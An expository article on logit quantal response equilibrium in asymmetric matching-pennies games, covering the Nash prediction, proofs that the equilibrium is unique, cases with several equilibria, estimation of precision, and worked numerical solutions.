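# Logit quantal response equilibrium in asymmetric matching-pennies games: why it is unique and how well it fits play

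## The game, the Nash prediction and the logit rule

In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The usual version has equal prizes. An asymmetric version makes one prize bigger, so that, for example, one player gains more from a match on heads than from a match on tails. Experimental economists have studied such games since the 1990s, partly because the standard theory, Nash equilibrium, oddly predicts that the player whose prize grows will choose heads and tails with the same probabilities as before.

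Logit quantal response equilibrium is an alternative to the Nash prediction for the same games. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied statistical models of individual choice to games. Players in these models sometimes make mistakes, but they make a mistake less often the more it lowers their expected payoff, and they expect the same of each other. Asymmetric matching pennies has exactly one such equilibrium for each level of accuracy in players' choices, and in it, unlike in the Nash equilibrium, players react to a change in their own prize.

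### The payoffs

The two players are Row and Column. Row chooses Up or Down, Column chooses Left or Right, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. Each cell lists Row's prize first and Column's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wins when Up meets Left or Down meets Right; Column wins otherwise. Row chooses Up with probability p, and Column chooses Left with probability q. When X = 1, the game is ordinary matching pennies. The economist Jack Ochs ran an experiment with X at 1, 4 and 9. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002 working paper; journal article 2003) starts from his games.

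They mention two everyday cases. In a penalty kick, the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side where the ball goes, and the kicker wants the opposite. In an audit, the manager wants the auditor to come only when the books are in order, while the auditor prefers to catch sloppy record keepers. The penalty kick is close to a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Auditing is not, and neither is the game in the table when X differs from 1, because the two prizes then add up to X in one cell and to 1 in the other three.

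In the audit example, Row is the manager, who plays Up by keeping good books and Down by not bothering. Column is the auditor, who plays Left by auditing and Right by staying away. X is the manager's reward for passing an audit. If the company raises X, most people would guess that managers will keep better books.

### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium in this game, because one player would always switch. At (Up, Left), Column prefers Right. At (Up, Right), Row prefers Down. At (Down, Right), Column prefers Left, and at (Down, Left), Row prefers Up. In equilibrium, the players must therefore randomize.

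Players who mix two options must expect the same from both, since otherwise they would do better to put all the weight on the better one. Row expects Xq from Up and 1 − q from Down. The two are equal when

q = 1/(X + 1).

Column expects 1 − p from Left, which wins when Row plays Down, and p from Right, which wins when Row plays Up. These are equal when

p = 1/2.

So for X = 1, 4 and 9, Column should choose Left with probability 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and Row should choose Up half the time in all three games. X is a payoff to Row, but it appears only in the formula for Column's behaviour.

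This is because each player's indifference determines the opponent's probability. If Column's prizes are c at (Up, Right) and d at (Down, Left) instead of 1 and 1, Column is indifferent when pc = (1 − p)d, so p = d/(c + d), which does not depend on Row's prizes. This does not mean that Row tries to keep Column indifferent. Suppose X jumps from 1 to 9 while both players are still tossing coins. Up now pays Row 4.5 on average and Down pays 0.5, so Row moves to Up. Column notices and moves to Right, which wins against Up, and Right becomes so common that Up loses its appeal. The players reach equilibrium only when the probability of Left has fallen to q = 0.1, so that Up and Down each pay Row 0.9, and p is back at one half, because at any other p Column would always choose the same side. In the audit example, the larger reward leaves the managers' record keeping unchanged and reduces the frequency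 of audits.

People do not behave this way in experiments. In Ochs's games, players in Row's role chose Up more often when X was larger, which economists call the own-payoff effect.

### The logit response

Nash equilibrium rests on best responses, and a best response takes no account of the size of a gain. If Up is better than Down by a thousandth of a cent, Row plays Up for certain, just as Row would for a difference of a hundred dollars. The logit response replaces this jump with a smooth curve. If two options have expected payoffs π₁ and π₂, a player chooses them with odds

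Pr(1)/Pr(2) = exp(λ(π₁ − π₂)),

or, in terms of the probability itself,

Pr(1) = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(π₁ − π₂))).

The number λ is the player's precision. When λ = 1, a player chooses the worse of two options 27 per cent of the time if its expected payoff is 1 lower, and about 5 per cent of the time if it is 3 lower. If the expected payoffs are equal, the player chooses each option half the time, whatever λ is.

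Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the formula to psychology experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. The subjects rarely erred when the signals differed greatly and came close to guessing when they were nearly equal. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that adding more options should not change the odds between any two. The odds then take the form v(π₁)/v(π₂) for some positive scale v.

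The simplest scale is v(π) = π, under which a person choosing between payoffs of 1 and 2 picks the larger two times in three. This scale fails when payoffs are negative, and its predictions change when everyone receives a fixed bonus. Adding 10 to both payoffs lowers the chance of picking the larger from 67 to 52 per cent, although the difference between them is still 1. If adding a constant c to every payoff must leave the odds unchanged, then v(π + c)/v(π) must be the same for every π. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, so Luce's axiom and invariance to added constants together give the logit formula.

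One objection to the axiom is that it doesn't account for similarity between options. McFadden (1976) illustrates this in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of such models, with a choice between a pony and a bicycle. Suppose people split evenly between them, and someone then offers a second bicycle of another colour. We would expect half to still choose the pony, but under Luce's axiom its share drops to a third. The objection doesn't apply to matching pennies, because each player always has the same two options.

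The same formula has a second derivation, in which players do maximise but on payoffs that contain a random element. Suppose a player compares π₁ + ε₁/λ with π₂ + ε₂/λ, where the shocks ε₁ and ε₂ are visible to that player alone. The player takes option 1 when ε₂ − ε₁ is smaller than d = λ(π₁ − π₂). Now let both shocks be independent draws from the extreme-value distribution, for which the chance of a draw below y is exp(−e^(−y)). If ε₁ equals y, then ε₂ is below y + d with probability exp(−e^(−y−d)). Weighting this by the density of ε₁, which is e^(−y)exp(−e^(−y)), and integrating over y with the substitution t = e^(−y) leaves

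Pr(1) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) dt = 1/(1 + e^(−d)),

which is the logit response. McFadden adds that, among independent shocks with a common distribution, only this distribution yields Luce's rule in general. He calls it the Weibull distribution; it also goes by the name double exponential, and all three labels refer to the same formula. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had used normally distributed shocks in 1927, which give the probit curve, a similar S-shape with no such tidy expression for more than two options.

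The shocks may represent errors of perception, as with the lights. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) point out that they may equally represent differences between people in risk aversion, envy or altruism that the researcher has left out of the payoffs. In that case nobody makes a mistake, and the choices look random only because the researcher cannot see the shocks. Choice frequencies alone cannot distinguish the two interpretations, because both produce the same curve.

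### Quantal response equilibrium

The logit formula is enough to describe a single decision-maker facing fixed payoffs. In a game, though, Row's expected payoffs depend on what Column does, and Column's on what Row does. McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium (QRE) therefore requires each player to respond noisily to the probabilities with which the other player actually chooses. A QRE in which the noisy responses follow the logit formula is called a logit equilibrium.

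For asymmetric matching pennies this means solving two equations at once. Up beats Down by Xq − (1 − q) = (X + 1)q − 1, and Left beats Right by (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. Putting these differences into the logit response gives

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ[(X + 1)q − 1])),

q = 1/(1 + exp(−λ[1 − 2p])).

Each unknown appears inside an exponential in the other's equation, so in general there is no formula for the solution, but a candidate is easy to check. For X = 9 and λ = 1, one candidate is p = 0.894 and q = 0.313. Row then expects about 2.81 from Up and 0.69 from Down. The difference of roughly 2.13 gives odds of 8.4 to 1 in favour of Up, or a probability of 0.894. Column expects 0.106 from Left and 0.894 from Right, which gives Left a probability of 0.313. Both probabilities match the candidate, so the pair is an equilibrium.

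The Nash probabilities fail the same test. At p = 1/2 Column is indifferent, so a logit Column would choose Left half the time rather than the one time in ten that keeps Row indifferent. Column chooses Left less than half the time only if Right has a higher payoff, which requires Row to play Up more than half the time. This explains the own-payoff effect. The Nash probabilities pass the test only when X = 1, where p = q = 1/2 solves both equations at every precision.

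Goeree and colleagues compare the players' best responses to supply and demand curves. The horizontal axis shows Column's probability of Right, and the vertical axis shows p, Row's probability of Up, which plays the role of price. Row's best response looks like a demand curve with a single step. Row plays Up for certain when Right is uncommon and Down for certain once Right is common enough. Column's best response is flat at one half, like perfectly elastic supply. Raising X moves the step in demand to the right, but p does not change because supply is flat. Noise makes Column's curve slope upwards, so the same shift in demand raises p.

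The comparison also shows why QRE differs from adding random errors to the Nash prediction. Errors added afterwards would leave Row's average at one half if they were equally likely in either direction. In a QRE, Column's errors change Row's expected payoffs and Row's response changes Column's, so the average itself moves.

If players' departures from best response come from private shocks, a QRE is also a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which each player knows their own shocks but only the distribution of the other player's. John Harsanyi analysed games of this kind in 1973, but he studied what happens as the shocks shrink towards zero, whereas in QRE they remain.

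### What precision measures

At λ = 0 payoffs have no influence and both equations give a probability of one half. As λ grows the curves steepen, and at λ = infinity any difference in payoff, however small, decides the choice. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as λ goes to infinity, so in this game they must approach its only Nash equilibrium. Players still mix when λ is very large because the payoff differences shrink towards zero as λ rises, and their product with λ stays finite. When X = 9, a tiny advantage for Right is then enough to make Column choose it nine times in ten.

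Both players have the same precision, λ, in the two equations. Giving each player a separate precision would let the model match a much wider range of behaviour. In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues defend the common value by arguing that experimenters assign roles at random, so there is no reason to expect Row players to be more careful than Column players.

The exponent λ(π₁ − π₂) has to be a pure number, so the unit of λ is one over payoff. Many papers instead use the noise parameter µ = 1/λ, which has the unit of payoff and a more direct meaning. It is the payoff advantage at which a player chooses the better option with odds of e to 1, or about 73 per cent of the time. If µ is 10 cents, its value is 10 when payoffs are recorded in cents and 0.1 when they are recorded in dollars, though the behaviour is identical. The table above uses the smaller prize as the unit. If that prize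 is 10 cents, λ = 3 becomes 0.3 when payoffs are recorded in cents and 30 when they are recorded in dollars.

Doubling every prize does not change the Nash probabilities, but in the logit equations it has the same effect as doubling λ, so players should make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher.

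## Proof that there is exactly one logit equilibrium

Asymmetric matching pennies has exactly one logit equilibrium at each precision, because p rises with q in one logit equation and q falls as p rises in the other. For X = 9 and λ = 1, the equilibrium is p = 0.894 and q = 0.313. Some other games have several logit equilibria at the same precision, and the model then makes several predictions.

### The crossing argument

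Let R(q) be Row's logit response to q, the right-hand side of the first logit equation, and let C(p) be Column's logit response to p, the right-hand side of the second. Assume λ > 0, since at λ = 0 both players choose each action with probability 1/2. Row wants a match, so Up's payoff rises relative to Down's as Left becomes more likely, and R increases with q. Column wants a mismatch, so Left's payoff falls relative to Right's as Up becomes more likely, and C decreases with p.

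An equilibrium needs p = R(q) and q = C(p) together. Substituting the second equation into the first leaves one equation in one unknown,

p = F(p), where F(p) = R(C(p)).

If p goes up, C(p) goes down, and so does R, so F is strictly decreasing. F is also continuous, and its values lie strictly between 0 and 1.

The difference F(p) − p is positive at p = 0, because F(0) is above 0, and negative at p = 1, because F(1) is below 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, so an equilibrium exists. The difference is also strictly decreasing, because F falls as p rises, so it is zero at only one value of p. The equilibrium q = C(p) is therefore unique too. When X = 9 and λ = 1, F falls from 0.998 at p = 0 to 0.844 at p = 1 and equals p at p = 0.894.

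A more usual way to prove that such an equation has one solution is to show that F is a contraction, meaning that a change in p always produces a smaller change in F(p). This works only for noisy players. In absolute value, the steepest slope of R is λ(X + 1)/4 and that of C is λ/2, so F is certainly a contraction when λ²(X + 1)/8 is below 1, which for X = 9 means λ below about 0.89. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, note that in games generally the logit responses form a contraction when λ is small enough, and that otherwise repeated substitution may not converge. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (2026) gives general conditions under which a logit fixed point is unique. The crossing argument needs no limit on λ because it uses only the signs of the slopes. At X = 9 and λ = 10, F has a slope of about −45 where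 it meets the diagonal, so repeated substitution would overshoot the equilibrium by a wide margin, but F still meets the diagonal only once.

### Unequal precision and curved utility

The proof also works when the players have different precisions. If Row has precision λ₁ and Column has λ₂, R still rises and C still falls, so there is exactly one equilibrium for each pair of positive precisions.

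The extreme cases, in which one player makes no errors at all, show where the own-payoff effect comes from. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) looks at this situation for two-by-two games in general. Here it can be solved by hand. If Column always best-responds and Row is noisy, Column will mix only when p = 1/2, and a noisy Row chooses Up half the time only when q = 1/(X + 1). The result is exactly the Nash equilibrium, however noisy Row is. If Row best-responds and Column is noisy, Row will mix only when q = 1/(X + 1), and Column chooses Left that rarely only when

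p = 1/2 + ln(X)/(2λ₂).

With X = 9 and λ₂ = 4, Row plays Up 77 per cent of the time. (If λ₂ is below ln X, the formula gives a value above 1 and Row always plays Up.) So Column's noise makes Row's behaviour depend on Row's own prize.

The prizes can also enter through a utility function. Suppose Row's utility u is any increasing function of money, and let Row's prizes be a at (Up, Left), b at (Up, Right), c at (Down, Left) and d at (Down, Right), with a > c and d > b. The advantage of Up over Down is

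q[u(a) − u(c)] − (1 − q)[u(d) − u(b)].

Both square brackets are positive, so the advantage rises with q. By the same calculation, Column's advantage of Left over Right falls with p, so the crossing argument still applies. Goeree and colleagues (2003) state in a footnote, without proof, that the logit equilibrium is unique for every noise level µ and every risk-aversion coefficient r. Their utility function increases in money for every r, so the argument above covers it. In one of their games, Column wants to match and Row wants to mismatch. Both slopes then change sign, and F still falls.

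The argument can fail if players care about each other's winnings, because the order of the payoffs may then change. Suppose Column values each unit that Row wins at α units of Column's own money. Column then gets αX instead of nothing from playing Left against Up. The slope of Column's payoff advantage changes from −2 to α(X + 1) − 2, which is positive at X = 9 if α exceeds 0.2. Both responses then slope upwards, so the proof no longer applies.

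### Where the equilibrium lies

For X above 1 and any finite positive λ, the equilibrium satisfies

p > 1/2 and 1/(X + 1) < q < 1/2.

To see why, suppose p were one half or less. Left would then be at least as good as Right for Column, so q would be at least one half. Row's advantage from Up would be at least (X + 1)/2 − 1, which is positive, so Row would choose Up more than half the time, contradicting the assumption. So p is above one half. Right is then better for Column, so q is below one half. Since Row chooses Up more than half the time, Up must pay more than Down, so q is above 1/(X + 1). For X between 0 and 1, all three inequalities reverse.

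So Row always plays Up more often than the Nash equilibrium predicts, and Column always plays Left more often than Nash predicts but less often than a coin-flipper would. If the players may have separate precisions, no tighter bounds are possible. Any pair inside them is the equilibrium for

λ₁ = ln(p/(1 − p))/((X + 1)q − 1) and λ₂ = ln((1 − q)/q)/(2p − 1).

For example, the pair p = 0.6 and q = 0.3 at X = 9 requires λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 4.2, so Column is about twenty times as precise as Row. With a common λ, the predictions all lie on a single curve through the region.

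### Without the logit formula

The logit formula has played little part so far, except to supply curves that slope the right way. In their 2005 paper, Goeree and colleagues replace it with four axioms about how a player's choice probabilities depend on expected payoffs:

- **Interiority:** the player chooses every action with positive probability, whatever the payoffs.
- **Continuity:** the probabilities are continuous and differentiable functions of the payoffs.
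- **Responsiveness:** if an action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, the player chooses that action more often.
- **Monotonicity:** the player chooses an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff.

Continuity and monotonicity together imply that a player chooses equally good actions equally often. A QRE is regular if both players' responses satisfy the axioms. Such an equilibrium exists by Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself sends some point to itself.

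The axioms address a criticism by Haile and co-authors, who showed in 2004 that QRE can reproduce any pattern of choices if the random payoff shocks may have any distribution. For example, suppose one option pays 1 and another pays 2, and the shock to the worse option is +2 nine times in ten and −18 otherwise. The shock averages zero, yet the player takes the worse option 90 per cent of the time, which monotonicity rules out.

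Proposition 4 of the same paper states that in a regular QRE of asymmetric matching pennies, Pr(Up) strictly increases with X and Pr(Left) strictly decreases. Its proof also establishes that the equilibrium is unique. In the paper's game, Row loses 1 on a mismatch instead of winning nothing, but the proof is the same for the payoffs used here. When q rises, Row's payoff from Up, Xq, rises and the payoff from Down, 1 − q, falls. By responsiveness, the first change makes Up more likely and the second makes Down less likely, so Row's p strictly increases with q. By the same reasoning, Column's q strictly decreases with p, and the crossing argument gives one equilibrium.

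When X increases, Column's response curve does not change, so either p rises and q falls, p falls and q rises, or both stay the same. In the last two cases, Xq would increase and 1 − q would not, so Row would play Up more often. That contradicts p falling or staying the same, so p must rise and q must fall.

Interiority, continuity and responsiveness are enough for this proof. Monotonicity keeps the equilibrium inside the bounds on p and q. Without it, a player with a fixed bias towards Down, who chooses it more often than Up even when the two have equal payoffs, could violate the bounds and still play Up more often as X rose.

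The axioms give the direction of the own-payoff effect, and the logit formula also gives its size:

dp/dX = λp(1 − p)q / (1 + 2(X + 1)λ²p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

The numerator is Row's reaction if Column did not adjust, and the denominator accounts for Column's move towards Right. At X = 9 and λ = 1, one more unit of prize would raise p by about 0.030 if q stayed fixed, but raises it by about 0.021 once Column responds.

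### A proof from relative entropy

The slope argument works because each player has a single probability to choose. With three or more actions, or more than two players, there is no single curve whose slope can be checked. A different proof covers zero-sum games of any size, and asymmetric matching pennies can be rewritten as a zero-sum game.

Relative entropy measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For two values p and p′ of Pr(Up) it is

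D(p‖p′) = p ln(p/p′) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)),

which is never negative and is zero only if p = p′. Adding D(p‖p′) and D(p′‖p) gives a symmetric distance, J(p, p′), which equals p − p′ times the difference between the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) and ln(p′/(1 − p′)).

Suppose (p, q) and (p′, q′) are both logit equilibria. The logit response makes the log-odds equal to λ times the payoff difference, so subtracting one equilibrium's equation from the other's and multiplying by p − p′ gives, for Row,

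J(p, p′)/λ = (X + 1)(p − p′)(q − q′),

and the same steps for Column give

J(q, q′)/λ = −2(p − p′)(q − q′).

When X = 1, the two right-hand sides add up to zero, so the two distances do too. Neither distance can be negative, so both are zero and the equilibria are the same. This is the two-player case of the proof in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026), which covers any number of players who interact in pairs and whose payoffs sum to zero. Such games can have many Nash equilibria but only one logit equilibrium at each positive noise level.

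When X differs from 1 the right-hand sides no longer cancel, but multiplying the Row equation by 2 and the Column equation by X + 1 before adding them restores the cancellation. The multiplication amounts to a change of units. If Column's prizes are (X + 1)/2 times as large and Column's precision is 2λ/(X + 1) instead of λ, Column behaves exactly as before. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs in all the cells where the opponent makes a given choice changes nothing either, because the player's own two options still differ by the same amount. With X = 9, these two steps turn the game into

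| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, −9 | 4, −4 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 5, −5 |

where Row has precision λ and Column has precision λ/5. Each cell sums to zero. At p = 0.894 and q = 0.313, Up is still better than Down by 2.13, and Right is better than Left by 3.94, which at a precision of 1/5 gives the same choice as the original difference of 0.788.

Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, call such games rescaled zero-sum games, a class that includes every two-by-two game whose only Nash equilibrium is in mixed strategies. Their uniqueness proof applies to many smooth responses besides the logit. A logit player can be described as maximising expected payoff plus a bonus for randomness, equal to the entropy of the player's own probabilities divided by λ. For any pair (p, q), they add up what each player would gain, bonus included, by switching to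 the best response to the other, with Column's gain weighted by (X + 1)/2 in this game. The total is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. The weight cancels the terms in which p and q multiply each other, which leaves a strictly convex function. This function has only one minimum, so there is only one equilibrium.

The same function shows that players can reach the equilibrium by learning. If both gradually adjust their choice frequencies towards their noisy response to the other's frequencies, its value keeps falling until they reach the equilibrium, whatever their starting point. Existence and uniqueness alone would not guarantee convergence.

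### Games with several logit equilibria

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) includes an example in which two stag hunters get 6 each, two hare hunters get 2 each, and a lone stag hunter gets 0 while the hare hunter gets 3. If the other player hunts stag with probability y, hunting stag has an expected payoff 5y − 2 higher than hunting hare. Each player's response therefore rises with the other's probability of hunting stag, so F also rises and can meet the diagonal more than once. At λ = 2 they meet three times, with both players hunting stag 2, 33 or 99.7 per cent of the time.

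For F to cross the diagonal more than once, its slope must reach 1 somewhere. A logit curve's slope is at most λ/4 times the slope of the payoff difference, so this game can have more than one equilibrium only if λ is at least 0.8. In matching pennies the slope of F is negative at every λ, so it never reaches 1.

When a game has several equilibria, the one players reach can depend on past noise levels. In a coordination game from *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2017), the first player starts in an equilibrium with a 5 per cent chance of choosing the first action. If that player's noise is raised until only one equilibrium is left and then lowered to its original level, the chance ends up at 99.7 per cent, even though the payoffs and both players' noise levels are the same as at the start.

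A game with only one Nash equilibrium can have several logit equilibria. Harris, McCallum and Harré (2023), in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, find this at finite precision in games including the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. They trace the extra equilibria to a pair of opposed pitchfork bifurcations, points at which one equilibrium splits into three or three merge into one.

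For example, suppose each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −0.05. At λ = 10 there are three logit equilibria. In one, both players cooperate 14 per cent of the time. In the other two, one player cooperates 31 per cent of the time and the other 3 per cent. Defecting gains 1 against a cooperator but only 0.05 against a defector, so a player whose opponent almost never cooperates loses little by cooperating and does so fairly often. This gives the opponent a strong reason to defect. Each player cooperates less as the other cooperates more, so F rises. At λ = 4 there is only one equilibrium, and the same is true at λ = 100.

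Kianercy and Galstyan also found extra equilibria in games with a single Nash equilibrium, but they concluded that these appear only when the two players have different noise levels. The example above has extra equilibria with equal noise, so that conclusion is wrong. They derive a quadratic equation for the noise level but overlook the case in which both roots are positive. This mistake does not affect their result for matching pennies, which follows from the opposite slopes.

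### One likelihood for each precision

Researchers usually estimate λ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value under which the observed choices are most probable. If Row players chose Up and Down N_U and N_D times, and Column players chose Left and Right N_L and N_R times, the log-likelihood is

N_U ln p + N_D ln(1 − p) + N_L ln q + N_R ln(1 − q),

where p and q are the equilibrium probabilities at λ. In matching pennies this is an ordinary function of λ, because each λ gives one p and one q. In a stag hunt it can take three values at the same λ, and the researcher has to decide which equilibrium the subjects were in. They may not all have been in the same one. At λ = 2, if half the pairs were in the equilibrium with mostly stag and half in the one with mostly hare, the average would be about 51 per cent stag, which is not an equilibrium.

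Bland and Turocy explain that when a game has several logit equilibria, researchers usually follow the branch that starts from coin-flipping at λ = 0, although the best fit may lie on another branch. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, show that this branch need not end at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in a symmetric game is the one whose action does better against a coin-flipping opponent. Matching pennies has only one branch, so the choice does not arise.

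Bland and Turocy point out that although each λ has exactly one equilibrium, the log-likelihood in asymmetric matching pennies can have several local maxima over λ, so a search that stops at the first one may miss the best fit. The formula for λ₁ above gives only one λ for each predicted pair other than p = q = 1/2, so different precisions never give the same prediction when X differs from 1. When X = 1, every λ predicts p = q = 1/2, so the log-likelihood is flat and choice frequencies carry no information about precision.

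## Calculating play at each level of precision

No formula gives p and q for an arbitrary λ, but p can be found by solving p = F(p), where F(p) is Row's logit response to Column's logit response to p. This equation has exactly one solution, so even a crude search will find it.

### One solution by bisection

Take X = 9 and λ = 2. The two equations are then

q = 1/(1 + exp(−2(1 − 2p))),

p = 1/(1 + exp(−2(10q − 1))).

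The solution has p between 0.5 and 1, so the search starts at the midpoint, 0.75. Column's response to p = 0.75 is q = 0.2689, and Row's response to that is 0.9670. This is above 0.75, and F falls as p rises, so the solution must be higher than 0.75. The next guess is the midpoint of what remains, 0.875. Row's response is now 0.8387, which is below the guess, so the solution lies between 0.75 and 0.875. Repeating this gives:

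| Guess for p | Column's response q | Row's response F(p) | The solution is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7500 | 0.2689 | 0.9670 | higher |
| 0.8750 | 0.1824 | 0.8387 | lower |
| 0.8125 | 0.2227 | 0.9209 | higher |
| 0.8438 | 0.2018 | 0.8846 | higher |
| 0.8594 | 0.1919 | 0.8628 | higher |
| 0.8672 | 0.1871 | 0.8510 | lower |
| 0.8633 | 0.1895 | 0.8570 | lower |
| 0.8613 | 0.1907 | 0.8599 | lower |
| 0.8604 | 0.1913 | 0.8614 | higher |
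| 0.8608 | 0.1910 | 0.8606 | lower |
| 0.8606 | 0.1912 | 0.8610 | higher |

Eleven guesses narrow p to between 0.8606 and 0.8608, so p = 0.861 and q = 0.191 to three decimal places. Ten more guesses would give three more decimal places.

The equilibrium can be solved exactly at a few values of λ, which is useful for checking a program. If p = 1 − q, the two players' log-odds have the same size, so with a common λ their payoff advantages must be equal. Up's advantage is (X + 1)q − 1 and Right's is 2p − 1 = 1 − 2q, so q = 2/(X + 3). For X = 4 this gives p = 5/7 and q = 2/7 at λ = (7/3)ln(5/2), a point that Bland and Turocy use. For X = 9 it gives p = 5/6 and q = 1/6 at λ = 1.5 ln 5, or about 2.41.

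### How play changes as precision rises

The same search at other values of λ gives the path for X = 9. The last two columns show how much more Up pays than Down, and how much more Right pays than Left, when both players choose with these probabilities.

| λ | p = Pr(Up) | q = Pr(Left) | Up's advantage | Right's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.831 | 0.418 | 3.18 | 0.66 |
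| 1 | 0.894 | 0.313 | 2.13 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.861 | 0.191 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.117 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.555 | 0.101 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Infinity (Nash) | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |

As precision rises, Column's choice probability moves steadily from one half to the Nash probability. Row's probability starts at one half, which is already its Nash probability, then moves far from it and comes back.

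At λ = 0, both players choose each action half the time, whatever the payoffs. Row's expected payoff is then 4 higher from Up than from Down, so even a small increase in λ makes Row play Up more often. Column's expected payoffs from Left and Right are equal when Row plays Up half the time, so Column's play changes only as Row's does. For small λ, the probability of Up, p, is therefore about 1/2 + λ, while the probability of Left, q, is about 1/2 − λ²/2. At λ = 0.1, Row plays Up about 60 per cent of the time and Column still plays Left more than 49 per cent of the time.

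Raising λ further affects p in two ways. Row responds more strongly to Up's advantage, which raises p. Column responds more strongly to Row's frequent use of Up and so plays Left less often, which shrinks Up's advantage and lowers p. Bland and Turocy call these the payoff effect and the strategic effect. At λ = 1, the payoff effect raises Row's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), at a rate of 2.13 per unit of λ, and the strategic effect lowers them at a rate of 1.82, so p is still rising slowly. At λ = 2, the rates are 0.91 and 1.44, so p is falling.

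Column's probability of Left, q, can't reverse direction in the same way. Suppose q stayed the same or rose when λ increased. Up's advantage would then be at least as large as before, and Row would respond to it more precisely, so p would rise. That would increase Right's advantage, and because Column would also respond more precisely, q would fall, which contradicts the assumption. So q falls whenever λ increases, going from 0.5 to 0.1.

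The exact turning point for Row comes from eliminating λ. Each player's equation can be solved for λ, and since both players have the same λ, the two expressions are equal:

(2p − 1) ln(p/(1 − p)) = ((X + 1)q − 1) ln((1 − q)/q).

The left side depends only on p. It is zero at p = 1/2 and grows as p rises. The right side depends only on q. It is zero at both ends of Column's path, at q = 1/2 because the logarithm is zero and at q = 1/(X + 1) because Up has no advantage there. Between them it is positive, with a single peak. So as q falls from 1/2 to 1/(X + 1), p, Row's probability of Up, rises from 1/2 to a peak and then falls back to 1/2. For X = 9, p peaks at 0.896, where q = 0.287 and λ is about 1.15. For X = 4, p peaks at 0.732, where λ is about 1.38.

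The equation also gives the whole path without a search over two unknowns. For each value of q, we can find the p that makes the two sides equal and then calculate λ = ln((1 − q)/q)/(2p − 1).

These calculations give the model's predictions, some of which are quite restrictive. At X = 9, no common λ gives a p above 0.896. If Row players settled on playing Up 95 per cent of the time, the prediction of the model with money payoffs and one λ for both players would be wrong. The calculations can't show that people's choices lie near the curve, and they don't determine λ, which researchers have to estimate from choices.

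### Very precise players

When λ is large, a short formula replaces the search. Column's equation, rearranged, is

p = 1/2 + ln((1 − q)/q)/(2λ),

which holds exactly at every λ. As λ grows, q approaches 1/(X + 1), so (1 − q)/q approaches X, and

p ≈ 1/2 + ln(X)/(2λ).

For X = 9 and λ = 20, the formula gives 0.5549, and the exact value is 0.5546. At λ = 5 it gives 0.720 instead of 0.702, and at λ = 2 it gives 1.049, which isn't a probability. The formula always overestimates because q is above 1/(X + 1), so the logarithm is below ln(X).

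A logit Column plays Left one time in ten when the log-odds in favour of Right are ln(9), or about 2.2. Right's expected payoff must therefore exceed Left's by 2.2/λ, which keeps p above one half by an amount proportional to 1/λ. The same formula applies when an error-free Row faces a noisy Column, so when both players are very precise, Row's own errors hardly affect p.

Column converges faster. Row's equation says that Up's advantage, (X + 1)q − 1, equals Row's log-odds divided by λ. When p is close to one half the log-odds are about 4(p − 1/2), or 2 ln(X)/λ, and therefore

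q ≈ 1/(X + 1) + 2 ln(X)/((X + 1)λ²).

As λ grows, the gap between q and its Nash probability shrinks in proportion to 1/λ², while Row's gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/λ. At X = 9, Column is within one percentage point of Nash once λ reaches about 6.6, but Row isn't until λ reaches about 110. Column's choices can therefore look like Nash play when Row's don't. When λ is large, Row's distance from one half depends on X only through its logarithm, so raising X from 9 to 81 doubles that distance.

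### Why repeated substitution fails

A simpler procedure than bisection is to guess p, compute Column's response, compute Row's response to that, and use the result as the next guess. At λ = 1, the guesses converge to 0.894. Starting from p = 0.5, the next guesses are 0.982, 0.853, 0.909, 0.887, 0.896 and 0.893.

The method fails at λ = 2. Even if the first guess is 0.87, less than one percentage point from the solution, the next guesses are 0.847, 0.881, 0.829, 0.902, 0.791 and 0.940. They keep moving away until they alternate between about 0.60 and 0.998, neither of which is an equilibrium. When Row plays Up 99.8 per cent of the time, Column responds by playing Left 12 per cent of the time, and Row then plays Up only 60 per cent of the time. Column responds to that by playing Left 40 per cent of the time, and Row goes back to 99.8 per cent.

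Whether the guesses converge near the solution depends on the slope of F there, which is the product of the slopes of the two response curves:

F′(p) = −2(X + 1)λ²p(1 − p)q(1 − q).

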